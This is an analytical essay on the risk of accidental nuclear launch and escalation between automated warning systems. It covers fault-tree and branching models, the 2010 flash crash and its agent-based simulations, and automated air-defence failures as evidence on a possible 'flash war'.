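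The researchers gave each input a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn at random. They based the alarm rates on NORAD's yearly counts for 1977 to 1983. They assumed that the annual chance of a US-Russian crisis was between 0 and 6 percent, with 2 percent most likely, equivalent to one Cuban missile crisis in fifty years, and that a crisis lasted between 13 and 30 days.

The chance that a leader would launch was harder to set, because no leader has ever done it. Barrett and colleagues had no past case to use for a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. For calm periods, they used one case from 1995, when Russian warning officers thought a Norwegian scientific rocket might be a submarine missile and Russia's leaders decided not to respond. Updating the same starting assumption with that one decision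 lowers the average to one third.

The results depend on whether leaders might believe a false alarm in calm times:

| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | Leaders might fire in calm periods too | Leaders would fire only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90 percent range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The mean is well above the median because a small share of the runs produced very high probabilities. The median annual probability of 0.009 amounts to a chance of about 9 percent over ten years, and the ends of the range amount to 0.2 percent and 52 percent. The false alarms that warning systems already produce mattered far more than terrorism. In the case shown in the first column, they led to a mistaken warning at the president's level at a median rate of 0.01 a year, compared with 0.0006 for terrorist attacks.

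Unlike Sennott and Crissey, Barrett and colleagues do not assume automatic launch, but their inputs allow a rough estimate of how much it would add to the risk. A machine that fired on every alarm that reached the president's level would raise the average chance of launch from one half to 1 in a crisis, and from one third to 1 in calm periods. Crises and calm periods each account for about half of the mean risk, so doubling the crisis half and tripling the calm half would raise the mean from about 2 percent a year to about 5. The increase is not larger because the model already assumes that a president who receives such a warning is quite likely to believe it. If presidents would fire only one time in a hundred, a machine would raise the risk about a hundredfold.

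The researchers acknowledge that their alarm data were three decades old when they published, because NORAD stopped releasing the counts in the mid-1980s. The Soviet Union never released any, so the model treats Russian systems as equivalent to American ones. Perimeter is one known difference. A RAND paper lists a false indication of attack in that system as a separate way for Russia to launch by mistake, but the fault tree has no branch for it. The model also treats false alarms on the two sides as independent, although one side's alert can set off the other's sensors. More openness about procedures would help with some of this. Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, summarises the current American rules on missile warning, including how to avoid and manage errors, and proposes that nuclear-armed states share such procedures.

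### Moving submarines and lowering alert

Barrett and colleagues used the model to test two ways of reducing the risk. One is to keep missile submarines so far from the other side's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. This would leave many minutes to check a warning of a submarine attack, instead of almost none. If alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, an alarm that allows no decision time is certain to be unresolved at the deadline, while one that allows 16 minutes has a 1 percent chance of being unresolved.

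The other measure, proposed by the arms control analyst Pavel Podvig, is to take missiles off alert part of the time without letting the adversary know when. Barrett and colleagues modelled forces at lowered alert half the time and assumed that a false alarm in those periods would not lead to a launch. The table gives the median annual probabilities.

| | Leaders might fire in calm periods too | Leaders would fire only in a crisis |
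|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One state moves its submarines | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both move their submarines | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One state lowers alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both lower alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving the submarines away works best if the danger lies only in crises, because the fault tree uses decision time only for unresolved alarms during a crisis. It helps only if the other side believes the submarines have gone. The researchers point out that a state that relied on the extra minutes would also be more exposed to a surprise attack from a submarine that had secretly returned.

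The result for lowered alert follows almost directly from the assumption that missiles are off alert half the time, when a false alarm cannot cause a launch. The risk therefore falls by half when both states take part and by a quarter when one does. The model also applies the policy evenly, so in the last column states keep their missiles off alert for half of a nuclear crisis, when they would be least willing to do so. Podvig originally proposed keeping forces off alert most of the time. If states did so in all calm periods but not in a crisis, the risk would fall roughly to the crisis-only figure of 0.003. The policy's weak point is its reliance on secrecy, because a state that learned to detect the other's lowered alert before its own became detectable would know when to strike.

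A state could also give up launching before impact altogether. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that the United States would retaliate against a real Russian attack with or without a launch-under-attack rule. The rule therefore makes an American launch more likely only when the warning is false. This assumes that enough weapons and leaders would survive a first strike, which is a safer assumption for a state with submarines at sea. The rule could still make the retaliation larger, since missiles in silos would leave before the incoming warheads could destroy them.

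## Can two warning systems drive each other to higher alert?

Most of the estimates above treat one side's false alarms as independent of the other's. But a state that receives a warning usually takes precautions, such as starting its bombers' engines, and the other side can often see them. Blue's precaution then becomes a warning sign for Red. If Red responds with a precaution of its own, Blue has a second warning, this one real in the sense that Red's forces are getting ready. If this continues, the two warning systems behave like a single system, although no one designed them to.

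### A stockpile that sets itself off

In *Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* (1983), the mathematician Bernard Bereanu argued that two opposing arsenals in an arms race evolve into one uncontrollable stockpile that sets itself off at random. As Marsh describes the four-part model, a false alarm in the American warning system triggers the American launch system, which triggers the Soviet warning system, which triggers the Soviet launch system.

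The result depends on the assumptions that early-warning software always contains errors, which make it behave partly at random, and that computers take over more and more of the decisions. Under certain conditions, the probability that the stockpile sets itself off is then 1. Faster missiles, or missiles deployed closer to their targets, can raise the probability drastically.

If the chance of self-activation is the same every year, it will eventually happen, however small that chance is, but it could take a very long time. At one in a thousand per year, there is still a 37 percent chance that nothing has happened after a thousand years. If the yearly chance instead starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth every year, the chance that self-activation ever happens is only about 9.5 percent. Bereanu presented the paper as a technical proof that humanity cannot go on living with nuclear weapons,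 but the proof assumes that the yearly risk stays high enough for long enough, as it might in an endless arms race between ever more automated systems.

Marsh made the same objection to this model as to Sennott and Crissey's, that people stand between an alarm and a launch. She also pointed out that the American system uses completely separate computers to report missiles and to control launches. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reports that Soviet launch systems could not physically carry out an order in peacetime until the leadership had sent a preliminary command. The General Staff would then normally wait until it detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a mode in which a reserve command post might launch automatically, but the idea lacked support and the system never ran that way.

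This is a good answer to a model of automatic launches but a weaker one to a model of automatic alerts, because some American forces did raise their alert level without waiting for anyone to decide.

### Tight coupling

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, the political scientist Paul Bracken calls a system tightly coupled if a disturbance in one part quickly spreads through the rest. An army can lose a regiment and fight on, so it doesn't need to react to every small threat. A nuclear force may need to, because a single submarine could destroy much of the bomber fleet or kill the national leadership. Nuclear forces therefore rely on immediate warning, central direction and prearranged reactions.

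The NORAD alert of November 1979, caused by simulated attack data, shows how far a false alarm could spread. Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and missile and submarine bases across the United States automatically moved to a higher alert. After the chip failure of June 1980, crews prepared about a hundred B-52 bombers and the president's emergency aircraft for takeoff. If the alert had lasted a little longer, Bracken writes, the bombers would have left for positions over the Arctic, and warnings would have gone to American units from Korea to Germany. Soviet intelligence would probably have noticed these moves.

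Bracken does not think a single fault is likely to cause a war in peacetime. In his view, that risk fell over the preceding 25 years, because each new layer of the warning system brought new checks. He worries about several faults at once during a crisis, and his example is the night of 5 November 1956. Britain and France were attacking Suez, the Hungarian uprising was under way, and Moscow had just sent London and Paris a strong warning. Four reports then reached the Americans:

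| Report | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | Radar had picked up a flock of swans |
| A hundred Soviet fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
| A British bomber shot down over Syria | The bomber had a mechanical fault |
| A Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

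General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that the events might set off the NATO operations plan, which then called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The reports were more alarming together than any would have been alone, because their timing suggested they were connected. More sensors make such coincidences more common. If reports arrive independently, doubling their number makes a coincidence of four reports sixteen times as frequent.

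In all three incidents, the alarm spread through only one side's forces, but an incident in April 1978 involved both sides. Two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, and the US Navy tracked them with underwater microphones. To let Moscow know they had been detected, the Air Force raised the alert at several bomber bases and eventually moved the aircraft elsewhere. The Soviet Union apparently noticed this almost at once, and the submarines soon went back to their usual stations. Bracken points out that in a crisis the dispersal might have looked like preparation for an attack. Here the precaution made the Soviet side back off, so the case is evidence that each side could detect the other's actions, but not that the two warning systems would drive each other to higher alert.

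His case of a full spiral is the mobilisation of the European armies in 1914. He argues that the decision to mobilise started the chain reaction, not the assassination in Sarajevo. Each army's preparations prompted more from the others, and the alerts could move Europe toward war but not back. Every plan worked as intended. By the end, war seemed unavoidable, and the only choice left seemed to be whether to strike first or second.

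### Two stable systems that become unstable together

Boris Raushenbakh, a Soviet specialist in control theory, explained how such a spiral could occur without any malfunction in a chapter of Gromyko and Hellman's book called "Computer War". He had in mind space weapons that act so fast that computers would have to make the decisions. In his example, system A counts the danger signs it detects in system B and responds in proportion:

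| Danger signs at once | System A's response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Closer observation |
| 2 | Slow support work to prepare for action |
| 3 | Intermediate readiness |
| 4 | Full readiness |
| 5 | Non-nuclear attack, such as destroying satellites |
| 6 | Nuclear war |

When the signs disappear, A lowers its alert level again, so a stray signal does no harm if B ignores what A is doing. But B has a similar rule, and A's preparations count as danger signs under it.

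Suppose, as a simplification, that each system's level of response equals the number of warning signs it detects, and that each level adds one sign for the other side. A natural event in space gives A one sign, so A goes to level 1 and B follows. A now detects two signs, the event and B's reaction, and goes to level 2. It climbs one level per round and reaches nuclear war in the sixth. If the event ends after the third round, both systems stay at intermediate readiness because each is responding to the other. If B responds only half as strongly, A never goes above level 2, and both return to normal when the event ends.

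Control theorists call this kind of mutual escalation positive feedback, and Raushenbakh says that joining two stable systems often makes the whole unstable. Engineers normally deal with this by testing the combined system, but enemies design their systems in secret, so each side has to program its computers with a guess about the other. The two systems are first tested together in a real confrontation. In Raushenbakh's example, the outcome depends on how strongly each side reacts, but he doesn't estimate this for any real force.

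He also considers a fix in which the systems ignore minor signs and respond only to an attack. This would prevent the gradual climb in alert levels, but it still needs a threshold, which programmers have to set years in advance. If an attack normally produces five signs, three or four might mean a disguised attack or no attack at all, and an enemy could add decoys. The system would then rely on a single decision about when to fire, and like any other alarm, it could miss a real attack or respond to a false one.

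### A branching model of mutual alerts

The climb in Raushenbakh's example is regular, but real forces sometimes react to an alert and sometimes don't. A branching model, in which each event gives rise to a random number of further events, allows for this. Suppose that each alert step by one side triggers *m* further steps by the other on average. One initial step leads to *m* steps in reply, those lead to *m*² steps, and so on. The expected total, including the first step, is

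1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is below 1. There are two responses in a full loop, so the loop gain is *m*². At *m* = 1 or above, the sum has no limit.

Even then, a chain may stop by chance. Let *q* be the probability that a chain starting from one step eventually dies out. It dies out only if every step triggered by the first one also starts a chain that dies out. If there are *k* of these, the probability is *q*^*k*. If the number of triggered steps follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for independent random events, averaging over *k* gives

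*q* = exp(−*m*(1 − *q*))

For *m* = 1.1 the solution is *q* = 0.82, so the chance of a runaway is 18 percent.

| *m* | Chance that nothing follows the first step | Expected total steps | Chance of a runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 100 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 33% | no limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | 22% | no limit | 58% |

Forces are finite, so a runaway here means that the chain continues until both sides are at full alert. War does not necessarily follow.

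Chain lengths vary widely around the averages. With *m* at 0.9, about two chains in five end at the first step, while about one in sixty reaches a hundred steps or more. A government that had seen a dozen incidents end quickly would have learned little about the rare long ones.

### What raises *m*

A false alarm usually gets cleared up, and the alert it caused gets cancelled. The other side's delay therefore matters, because an alert that ends before the other side reacts triggers nothing. Suppose that Red would take *k* steps in reply to an alert that is still in force when Red is ready to act. If Red's delay is *w* minutes, and Blue cancels its alerts after *y* minutes on average, then with exponentially distributed durations

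*m* = *k* exp(−*w*/*y*)

With illustrative values of *k* = 2 and *y* = 10, *m* is 0.27 if Red takes 20 minutes to react, 0.74 if it takes 10, and 1.21 if it takes 5. The chain always dies out at the two longer delays, but at 5 minutes it has a 33 percent chance of a runaway. If Blue cannot cancel its steps, as in the mobilisations of 1914, *y* is infinite and *m* equals *k* whatever the delay, so reacting more slowly does not help.

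When responses are preset, cancelling an alarm is less likely to stop its effects. In June 1980, for example, an airborne command post took off in the Pacific after the all-clear. Sensors that feed many commands raise *k*, since one false report can make several forces react together, as in 1979, when fighters, missile bases and submarine bases all acted on the same test data.

A higher level of alert raises *m* through all of these channels. Bracken writes that going on alert removes some of the checks that normally damp the system's reactions. If *m* is 0.5 in peacetime but 1.1 at high alert, an incident that would have ended after two steps in peacetime has an 18 percent chance of a runaway at high alert, and five separate incidents have a 62 percent chance of producing at least one. A leader who raises the alert to show resolve therefore also makes it more likely that a false alarm, such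 as a flock of swans, will set off a runaway.

### Why past alerts stopped

In peacetime, *m* was almost certainly well below 1. None of the display conferences that Sennott counted led to a runaway, although most of them probably involved no step that Moscow could see. The evidence from crises is much thinner, with too few cases to rule out a value above 1. If *m* were 1.1, three crises with one incident each would all end safely 56 percent of the time, and even at 1.5 they would do so 7 percent of the time.

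People stopped some alarms, as on the night of 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported it as false. He may have done more to prevent a Soviet alert than a Soviet launch, although he is usually credited with averting a nuclear war. The procedures that Podvig describes suggest that, before a launch, senior officials would still have had to confer, send the preliminary command and normally wait for explosions.

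Rules also accounted for some of the damping. The Soviet Union did not keep nuclear-armed bombers on airborne or ground alert, so it had fewer steps to take in reply to American ones. It planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, and one Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive but could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A state that expects its surviving forces to be enough is under less pressure to answer every precaution. If the Soviet Union answered each American step with 0.5 steps on average and the United States answered each Soviet step with 1.5, the loop gain would be 0.75. One American step would then lead to six steps in total, including the first.

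Moscow never tried to explain these procedures to Washington, which interpreted the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s as a bid for a first-strike capability. American planners may therefore have reacted more strongly than the Soviet posture justified.

The third possible explanation for past restraint is that decisions were slow. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes that restraint partly to decisions that took hours instead of seconds, along with communication channels, mutual recognition of nuclear red lines, and slack between great powers and the smaller states they backed. But in 1914 people were in charge throughout and had days to decide, and they still did not stop. The main difference between 1914 and 1978 seems to be whether the steps could be undone. Bombers moved to another airfield can fly back, and submarines can turn around. This explanation fits the few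 cases available, but the crises also differed in many other ways, including the fear of nuclear war.

### What automation would remove and add

Suppose each step would trigger 1.8 further steps on average, but officers stop half of them, for example by telephoning a sensor site. Then *m* is 0.9, and every chain dies out. If a machine carries out all the steps, *m* is 1.8 and the chance of a runaway is 73 percent. These numbers are invented, but automation raises *m* whenever people can only cancel steps. People can also add steps, out of fear or a wish to look firm, and automation would remove those too.

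A warning system could also be programmed to damp escalation. Raushenbakh's system lowers its alert level as soon as the warning signs disappear, which the armies of 1914 could not do. A programmer could add a waiting time, or a rule that no increase in alert may exceed the one that prompted it. But the benefit depends on both sides' rules, and neither side can inspect the other's.

Better sensors would reduce the number of chains that start. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) contrasts the optimistic case, in which artificial intelligence (AI) reduces both false alarms and missed attacks, with the worry that it would remove judgements like Petrov's. When *m* is 0.9, halving the false alarms or lowering *m* to 0.8 would each halve the expected number of alert steps. If *m* is above 1, fewer false alarms mean fewer chances of a runaway, but each remaining alarm is as dangerous as before.

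Recent work on AI and warning mostly makes verbal arguments instead of formally modeling two coupled warning systems. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* comes closest to such a model because it connects its arguments to the rates at which great powers join smaller conflicts and those conflicts escalate. It judges that the capacity to de-escalate is somewhat likely to deteriorate as AI-generated disinformation makes crisis communication harder, though better early-warning tools could offset or even reverse this.

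Other recent arguments can be restated in terms of the branching model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence could make missiles and submarines much easier to locate. States would then have to take more ambiguous signs seriously, which would raise *k*. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes leaders who tighten their defence policies to look tough during negotiations and encode those policies directly in their drones, which would also raise *k*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls for safeguards that preserve time for verification, which would lengthen *w*.

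*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that feedback between agents can damp behaviour as well as amplify it, and predicts more instability in systems with more fast-moving agents. The branching model supports this prediction only if reactions speed up more than corrections do. If both sides react ten times faster and also cancel mistaken alerts ten times faster, *w*/*y* and *m* stay the same. The danger arises when machines speed up the reactions but a person still has to make the corrections.

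Estimating *m* for real forces would require a record of each side's alert steps and what the other side did next. Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent, and most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is also unsure about current Russian policy. The 2020 doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch as grounds for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version adds massive launches of aircraft and other weapons. This may be meant to make attackers less sure of themselves, and he thinks Russia has probably kept its old practice of waiting. If it hasn't, its *k* is higher than the Cold War record would suggest.

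## What do simulations of flash crashes show about interacting military machines?

Hardly any records exist of how two rival warning systems have reacted to each other, but financial exchanges log every trade. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped send American share prices down and most of the way back up within about half an hour. Economists have since recreated such flash crashes in agent-based models. Scharre's warning about a flash war draws on the same events, so its strength depends on what caused them and whether the same causes could exist between two armies.

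### The crash of 6 May 2010

The staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Bad news about European government debt had unsettled traders all day. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

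At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used a mix of manual trading and programs that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

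The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second and avoid holding much. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and began selling them at 2:41. The price fell 3 percent in four minutes. Then, for 14 seconds, these firms passed contracts among themselves, trading more than 27,000, about half of the market's volume, and ending up with only about 200 more than before. By then offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds, about nine times as fast as before.

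The selling program sold more when trading volume rose, on the assumption that a busier market could absorb more, but much of that volume came from traders reselling the same contracts. Suppose each contract the program sold led to *k* contracts of trading in the next minute. The program would respond by selling 0.09*k* more, so each round of sales would be larger than the last if *k* exceeded about 11. Nobody has measured *k*, but during those 14 seconds the fast traders traded about 135 contracts for every one they kept.

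At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers halted E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that this circuit breaker tripped when the waiting orders would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, about 0.6 percent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or withdraw orders but not trade, and an auction then set the new price. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, and sold 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the halt, while the price was rising.

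Individual shares collapsed separately as the E-mini recovered. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check the data for errors. Each pause protected the firm but also removed a buyer that other sellers needed. For some sell orders, the only quotes left were placeholders, which firms post at absurd prices when they have to quote something but don't want to trade. Shares in some well-known companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

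### What the trading records settle

Kirilenko and his co-authors had records, to the second, of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each one traded and held. The sixteen accounts they classed as high-frequency traders accounted for 29 percent of the volume on 6 May, down from an average of 34 percent on the previous three days, and together never held more than about 4,000 contracts. About 190 slower market makers, who also buy and sell all day, together never held more than 1,500. The fund was selling 75,000, so these traders could not hold most of the order.

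The fast traders did not change their behaviour in the crash. Their holdings rose and fell with the price on 6 May, in the same statistical relationship as on ordinary days. The pattern did change for the slower market makers, who usually buy when the price drops. A 2014 version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of everyone else. The published version draws no causal conclusion from the link between prices and holdings.

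Other researchers dispute how much the fund's order mattered. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would execute at once against waiting buyers. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind, and suggested that the normal link between E-mini prices and a matching share fund may have broken down. Another group found that trading was already unusually one-sided hours before the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors accused the London trader Navinder Sarao of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel.

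The sell order cannot fully explain the crash, because the price rose after the trading halt even though the program was selling more than twice as fast as before. The price rose because the halt brought in more buyers.

### How to build a simulated market

Most models of flash crashes copy the exchange's order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that are waiting for a match. Suppose buyers are offering to take 10 contracts at each whole price from $100 downwards. A sale of 30 contracts uses up the offers at $100, $99 and $98, so the last contract sells for $98. If the buyers have cut their offers to one contract at each price, the same sale drives the price to $71. A model without an order book usually makes the price fall in proportion to the amount sold, so it misses the larger fall that happens when buyers cut their offers.

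The modeller then gives every trader a rule for when to act, whether to buy or sell, how much, at what price, and how long to leave an unfilled order in the book. Mark Paddrik and colleagues built an early such model in 2012 and calibrated it to the E-mini market, using the trader types from the regulators' data. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge, 2018) reuses it with the following population. The last column is calculated from the other two.

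| Type of trader | Number | Average time between actions | Actions per second by the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,500 | 2 hours | 0.9 |
| Fundamental (long-term buyers and sellers) | 2,500 | 1 minute | 42 |
| Opportunistic | 1,600 | 2 minutes | 13 |
| Market maker | 320 | 20 seconds | 16 |
| High-frequency | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 46 |

In the simulation, 16 fast traders act more often than 2,500 fundamental traders. Each fast trader can hold at most 120 units, or 1,920 for the group, so they soon reach that limit when someone sells a large amount. None of the traders forecasts or learns. The simulation starts a crash by adding a seller that, like the fund's program, sets its orders at a fixed share of the previous minute's volume.

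Kang Gao and colleagues took a similar approach in a 2024 millisecond-scale model of the E-mini. The depth of the simulated crash depended on the seller's share of volume, how much the market makers were willing to hold, and how often the fundamental traders acted. The last two are properties of the middlemen and buyers, which fits what happened after the real halt.

The simulated circuit breaker in Paulin and colleagues' market stops trading for five seconds if the price falls 1.3 percent within one second. A steady fall at the average pace of the real crash's worst 15 seconds, about 0.11 percent a second, would not trip it. The real breaker measured where waiting orders were about to push the price, while the simulated one measures how far the price has already fallen, so the two may respond very differently to the same crash.

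### Crashes without a large seller

*Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) simulates a market in which no large seller sets off the crash. The market has 10,000 slow traders, who each act about every 20 minutes, and 100 fast ones. A fast trader acts only if the price moved by more than its own threshold in the previous minute. It then chooses at random whether to buy or sell, bases the size of its order on the orders on the other side of the book, and sets a price slightly beyond the best one there so that it trades at once. It cancels any unfilled part of the order after a minute, while a slow trader's order stays for 20.

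The researchers ran this market 50 times, for 1,200 simulated minutes each time. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5 percent and recovered within half an hour. Runs averaged 8.8 crashes. When the researchers removed the fast traders, there were no crashes and price volatility fell by three quarters.

Each fast trader is equally likely to buy or sell, but most of the active ones can still sell together because few are active at a time. Their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, so a price move of 1 percent activates about five of them, and the chance that at least four of the five sell is 19 percent. When that happens, a crash follows if the slow traders happen to be crowded on the buying side and the gap between buying and selling prices is wide. The crash then ends the imbalance by activating more fast traders. A move of 5 percent activates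 about 25, and the chance that at least 20 of those sell is only 0.2 percent.

Jacob Leal and colleagues also varied how long the fast traders' unfilled orders stay in the order book. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Minutes an order stays | Crashes per run | Average length in minutes | Minutes of crash per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 14 | 124 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 17 | 54 |
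| 10 | 2.1 | 20 | 43 |
| 15 | 1.7 | 19 | 32 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 24 | 24 |

Slower cancellation makes crashes rarer but longer, because old orders at crash prices stay in the book and hold the price down. The researchers therefore warn regulators that a fee on cancelled orders could slow recoveries. In their results, though, the total time spent in a crash falls by four fifths, so slower cancellation looks beneficial overall. The averages may even understate the gain, because an average of exactly one crash per run, with almost no variation between runs, is strange for a random process and may mean that runs without a crash were left out.

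There are two reasons to be cautious about this model. First, it simulates 1,200 minutes, or about three trading days, and produces nearly three crashes of at least 5 percent per day. Such crashes are rare in the market as a whole, which is why the 2010 crash drew so much attention. Second, its "high-frequency" traders act at most once a minute. They differ from the slow traders mainly because price moves activate them and because they price and cancel their orders differently. The model is good evidence that a mixture of trading rules can cause crashes, but it offers little evidence about trading at millisecond speeds.

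The parameters are also hard to determine. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016) discusses a 2015 model of fast and slow traders that set most order prices in the same way, and finds that quite different values of the model's behavioural parameters fitted the data about equally well.

### How a crash spreads

Paulin and colleagues connected many copies of the order-book market, one for each asset, to a network of investment funds that have borrowed from a bank. Suppose a fund with $100 of its own borrows $400 and buys $500 of shares. Its leverage, the loan divided by its own capital, is 4. If the shares fall 5 percent, the fund's own capital drops to $75 and its leverage rises to 5.3. To get back to 4, it has to sell $100 of shares, about a fifth of its holding. Those sales push the price down further, so every other fund that owns the shares takes a loss.

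The bank demands sales once the fund's leverage exceeds a set multiple of its starting value. In this illustrative fund, a multiple of 1.25 forces sales after prices fall 4 percent, and a multiple of 2 forces them only after prices fall 10 percent. The higher multiple prevents small shocks from spreading, but it leaves the bank closer to a loss if prices keep falling.

Some of the simulations' results were counterintuitive. When many funds hold the same assets, the speed of contagion does not consistently rise or fall as each fund spreads its money over more assets. In some circumstances, more overlap between the funds made the system more stable. Paulin and colleagues also measured how much time regulators have to intervene while a crash is spreading, and concluded that precautions taken beforehand may work better than reactions. However, some of their assumptions make contagion more likely.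 The funds have no spare cash, and when the bank demands sales, they sell some of every asset as fast as they can.

*Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026) continues the work on borrowing, using an order-book model to study how leverage can cause a shortage of buyers when prices are only weakly tied to an asset's value. Learning plays a much smaller part in the models above. Jacob Leal's slow traders learn only by tending to pick whichever of two strategies, following the trend or trading towards the asset's real value, earned more in the last minute. The fast traders never change their rules. These simulated markets contain nothing comparable to armed forces that retrain their software between clashes.

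### The case for a flash war

The argument holds even if no machine malfunctions. If two states station forces along a border that pick targets faster than a person can follow, neither can slow down alone, because the side that waits for a human decision loses the exchange. Horowitz and colleagues call this the need to fight at machine speed, and expect it to raise the risk of unintended escalation. As with Raushenbakh's two systems, the first full test of how the forces interact would be a real confrontation.

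Human supervisors may not help much even if they are present. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people in a crisis defer to the system instead of using their own judgement. An enemy will try to create situations the software's designers did not expect. Image recognition and similar programs can misidentify doctored data with high confidence. A side that is losing quickly may turn to riskier nuclear postures, and no authority above both armies can call a halt.

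The evidence from the 2010 flash crash supports the first step of this argument well. A selling program followed its owner's instructions, sixteen high-frequency traders traded as they usually did, and trading firms' systems paused as designed, yet the market crashed. Similarly, a state that certified each of its drones as free of faults would learn little about how they would behave around another state's drones.

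The models also support the idea that the mixture of rules matters. In Jacob Leal's model, slow traders never crash the market by themselves. In Paulin's networks, the same bank rule can be harmless or ruinous depending on who owns what. These results are a reason not to judge a retaliation rule in isolation, whether it is tit-for-tat or one a contractor has trained.

The evidence that speed matters comes more from records of the crash than from the simulations. The regulators thought long-term buyers were unable or unwilling to step in during the last 15 seconds of the fall, and a five-second pause in trading was enough to bring some of them back. But speed also let the market recover. Similarly, a military force that can shoot within a second can stop just as quickly if its rule includes a condition for stopping.

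### Where the comparison fails

A flash crash is a shortage of willing buyers, so traders who withdraw make it worse, as the firms whose programs paused did on 6 May. Withdrawal would instead end a fight between two drone swarms. The crash resembled an exchange of fire only in its volume loop, in which the fund's program and the fast traders each raised the other's activity. The rest of the crash, including the worst prices, came from programs that stopped trading.

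Traders can also profit by buying during a crash, which pushes prices back up without anyone planning it. Someone who believes a company is worth $40 a share has reason to buy at $20, and more reason if the price falls further. There is no comparable reward for intervening between two swarms, and although mediators have other reasons to intervene, they don't arrive within seconds.

All trading in the E-mini ran on one exchange, so a single computer could stop everyone at once. Shares traded in many places, and participants paused at different times. The E-mini fell about 5 percent and recovered, while some shares fell to a penny. A study by Ananth Madhavan found that the exchange-traded funds that traded at placeholder prices were those with trading relatively scattered across venues. Rival militaries, with their own commanders and limits, look far more like the scattered market than like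 the E-mini.

The aftermath would also be harder to deal with. Missile strikes can't be reversed the way the exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades. Investigators had a complete log of the E-mini market and still disagree about the cause of the crash. After a clash between two automated forces, each government would have only its own records, keep them secret, and have a motive to say that the other side fired first. Researchers can also compare many smaller flash crashes in markets, but there has been no flash war to study.

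### Failures of automated air defences

The closest military evidence comes from air defences that fire automatically, including the Patriot battery that killed a US Navy pilot in April 2003. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* launched chaff, clouds of metal strips that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The frigate *Jarrett*, a few miles away, had its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode. Although both ships' defences were working as designed, the gun locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*.

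On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a rounding error in its clock had grown to about a third of a second, enough to make it look for the missile in the wrong place. This software fault caused a missed detection. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in the invasion of Iraq made the opposite error when it classified a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both of its crew.

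Within days of that, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot's instruments warned of the lock, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. The machine's error had drawn a response, which is half of a feedback loop. The exchange stopped there partly because the pilot and the battery belonged to the same force. Officers could find out within hours who had done what, and nobody had a rule for retaliating against their own side.

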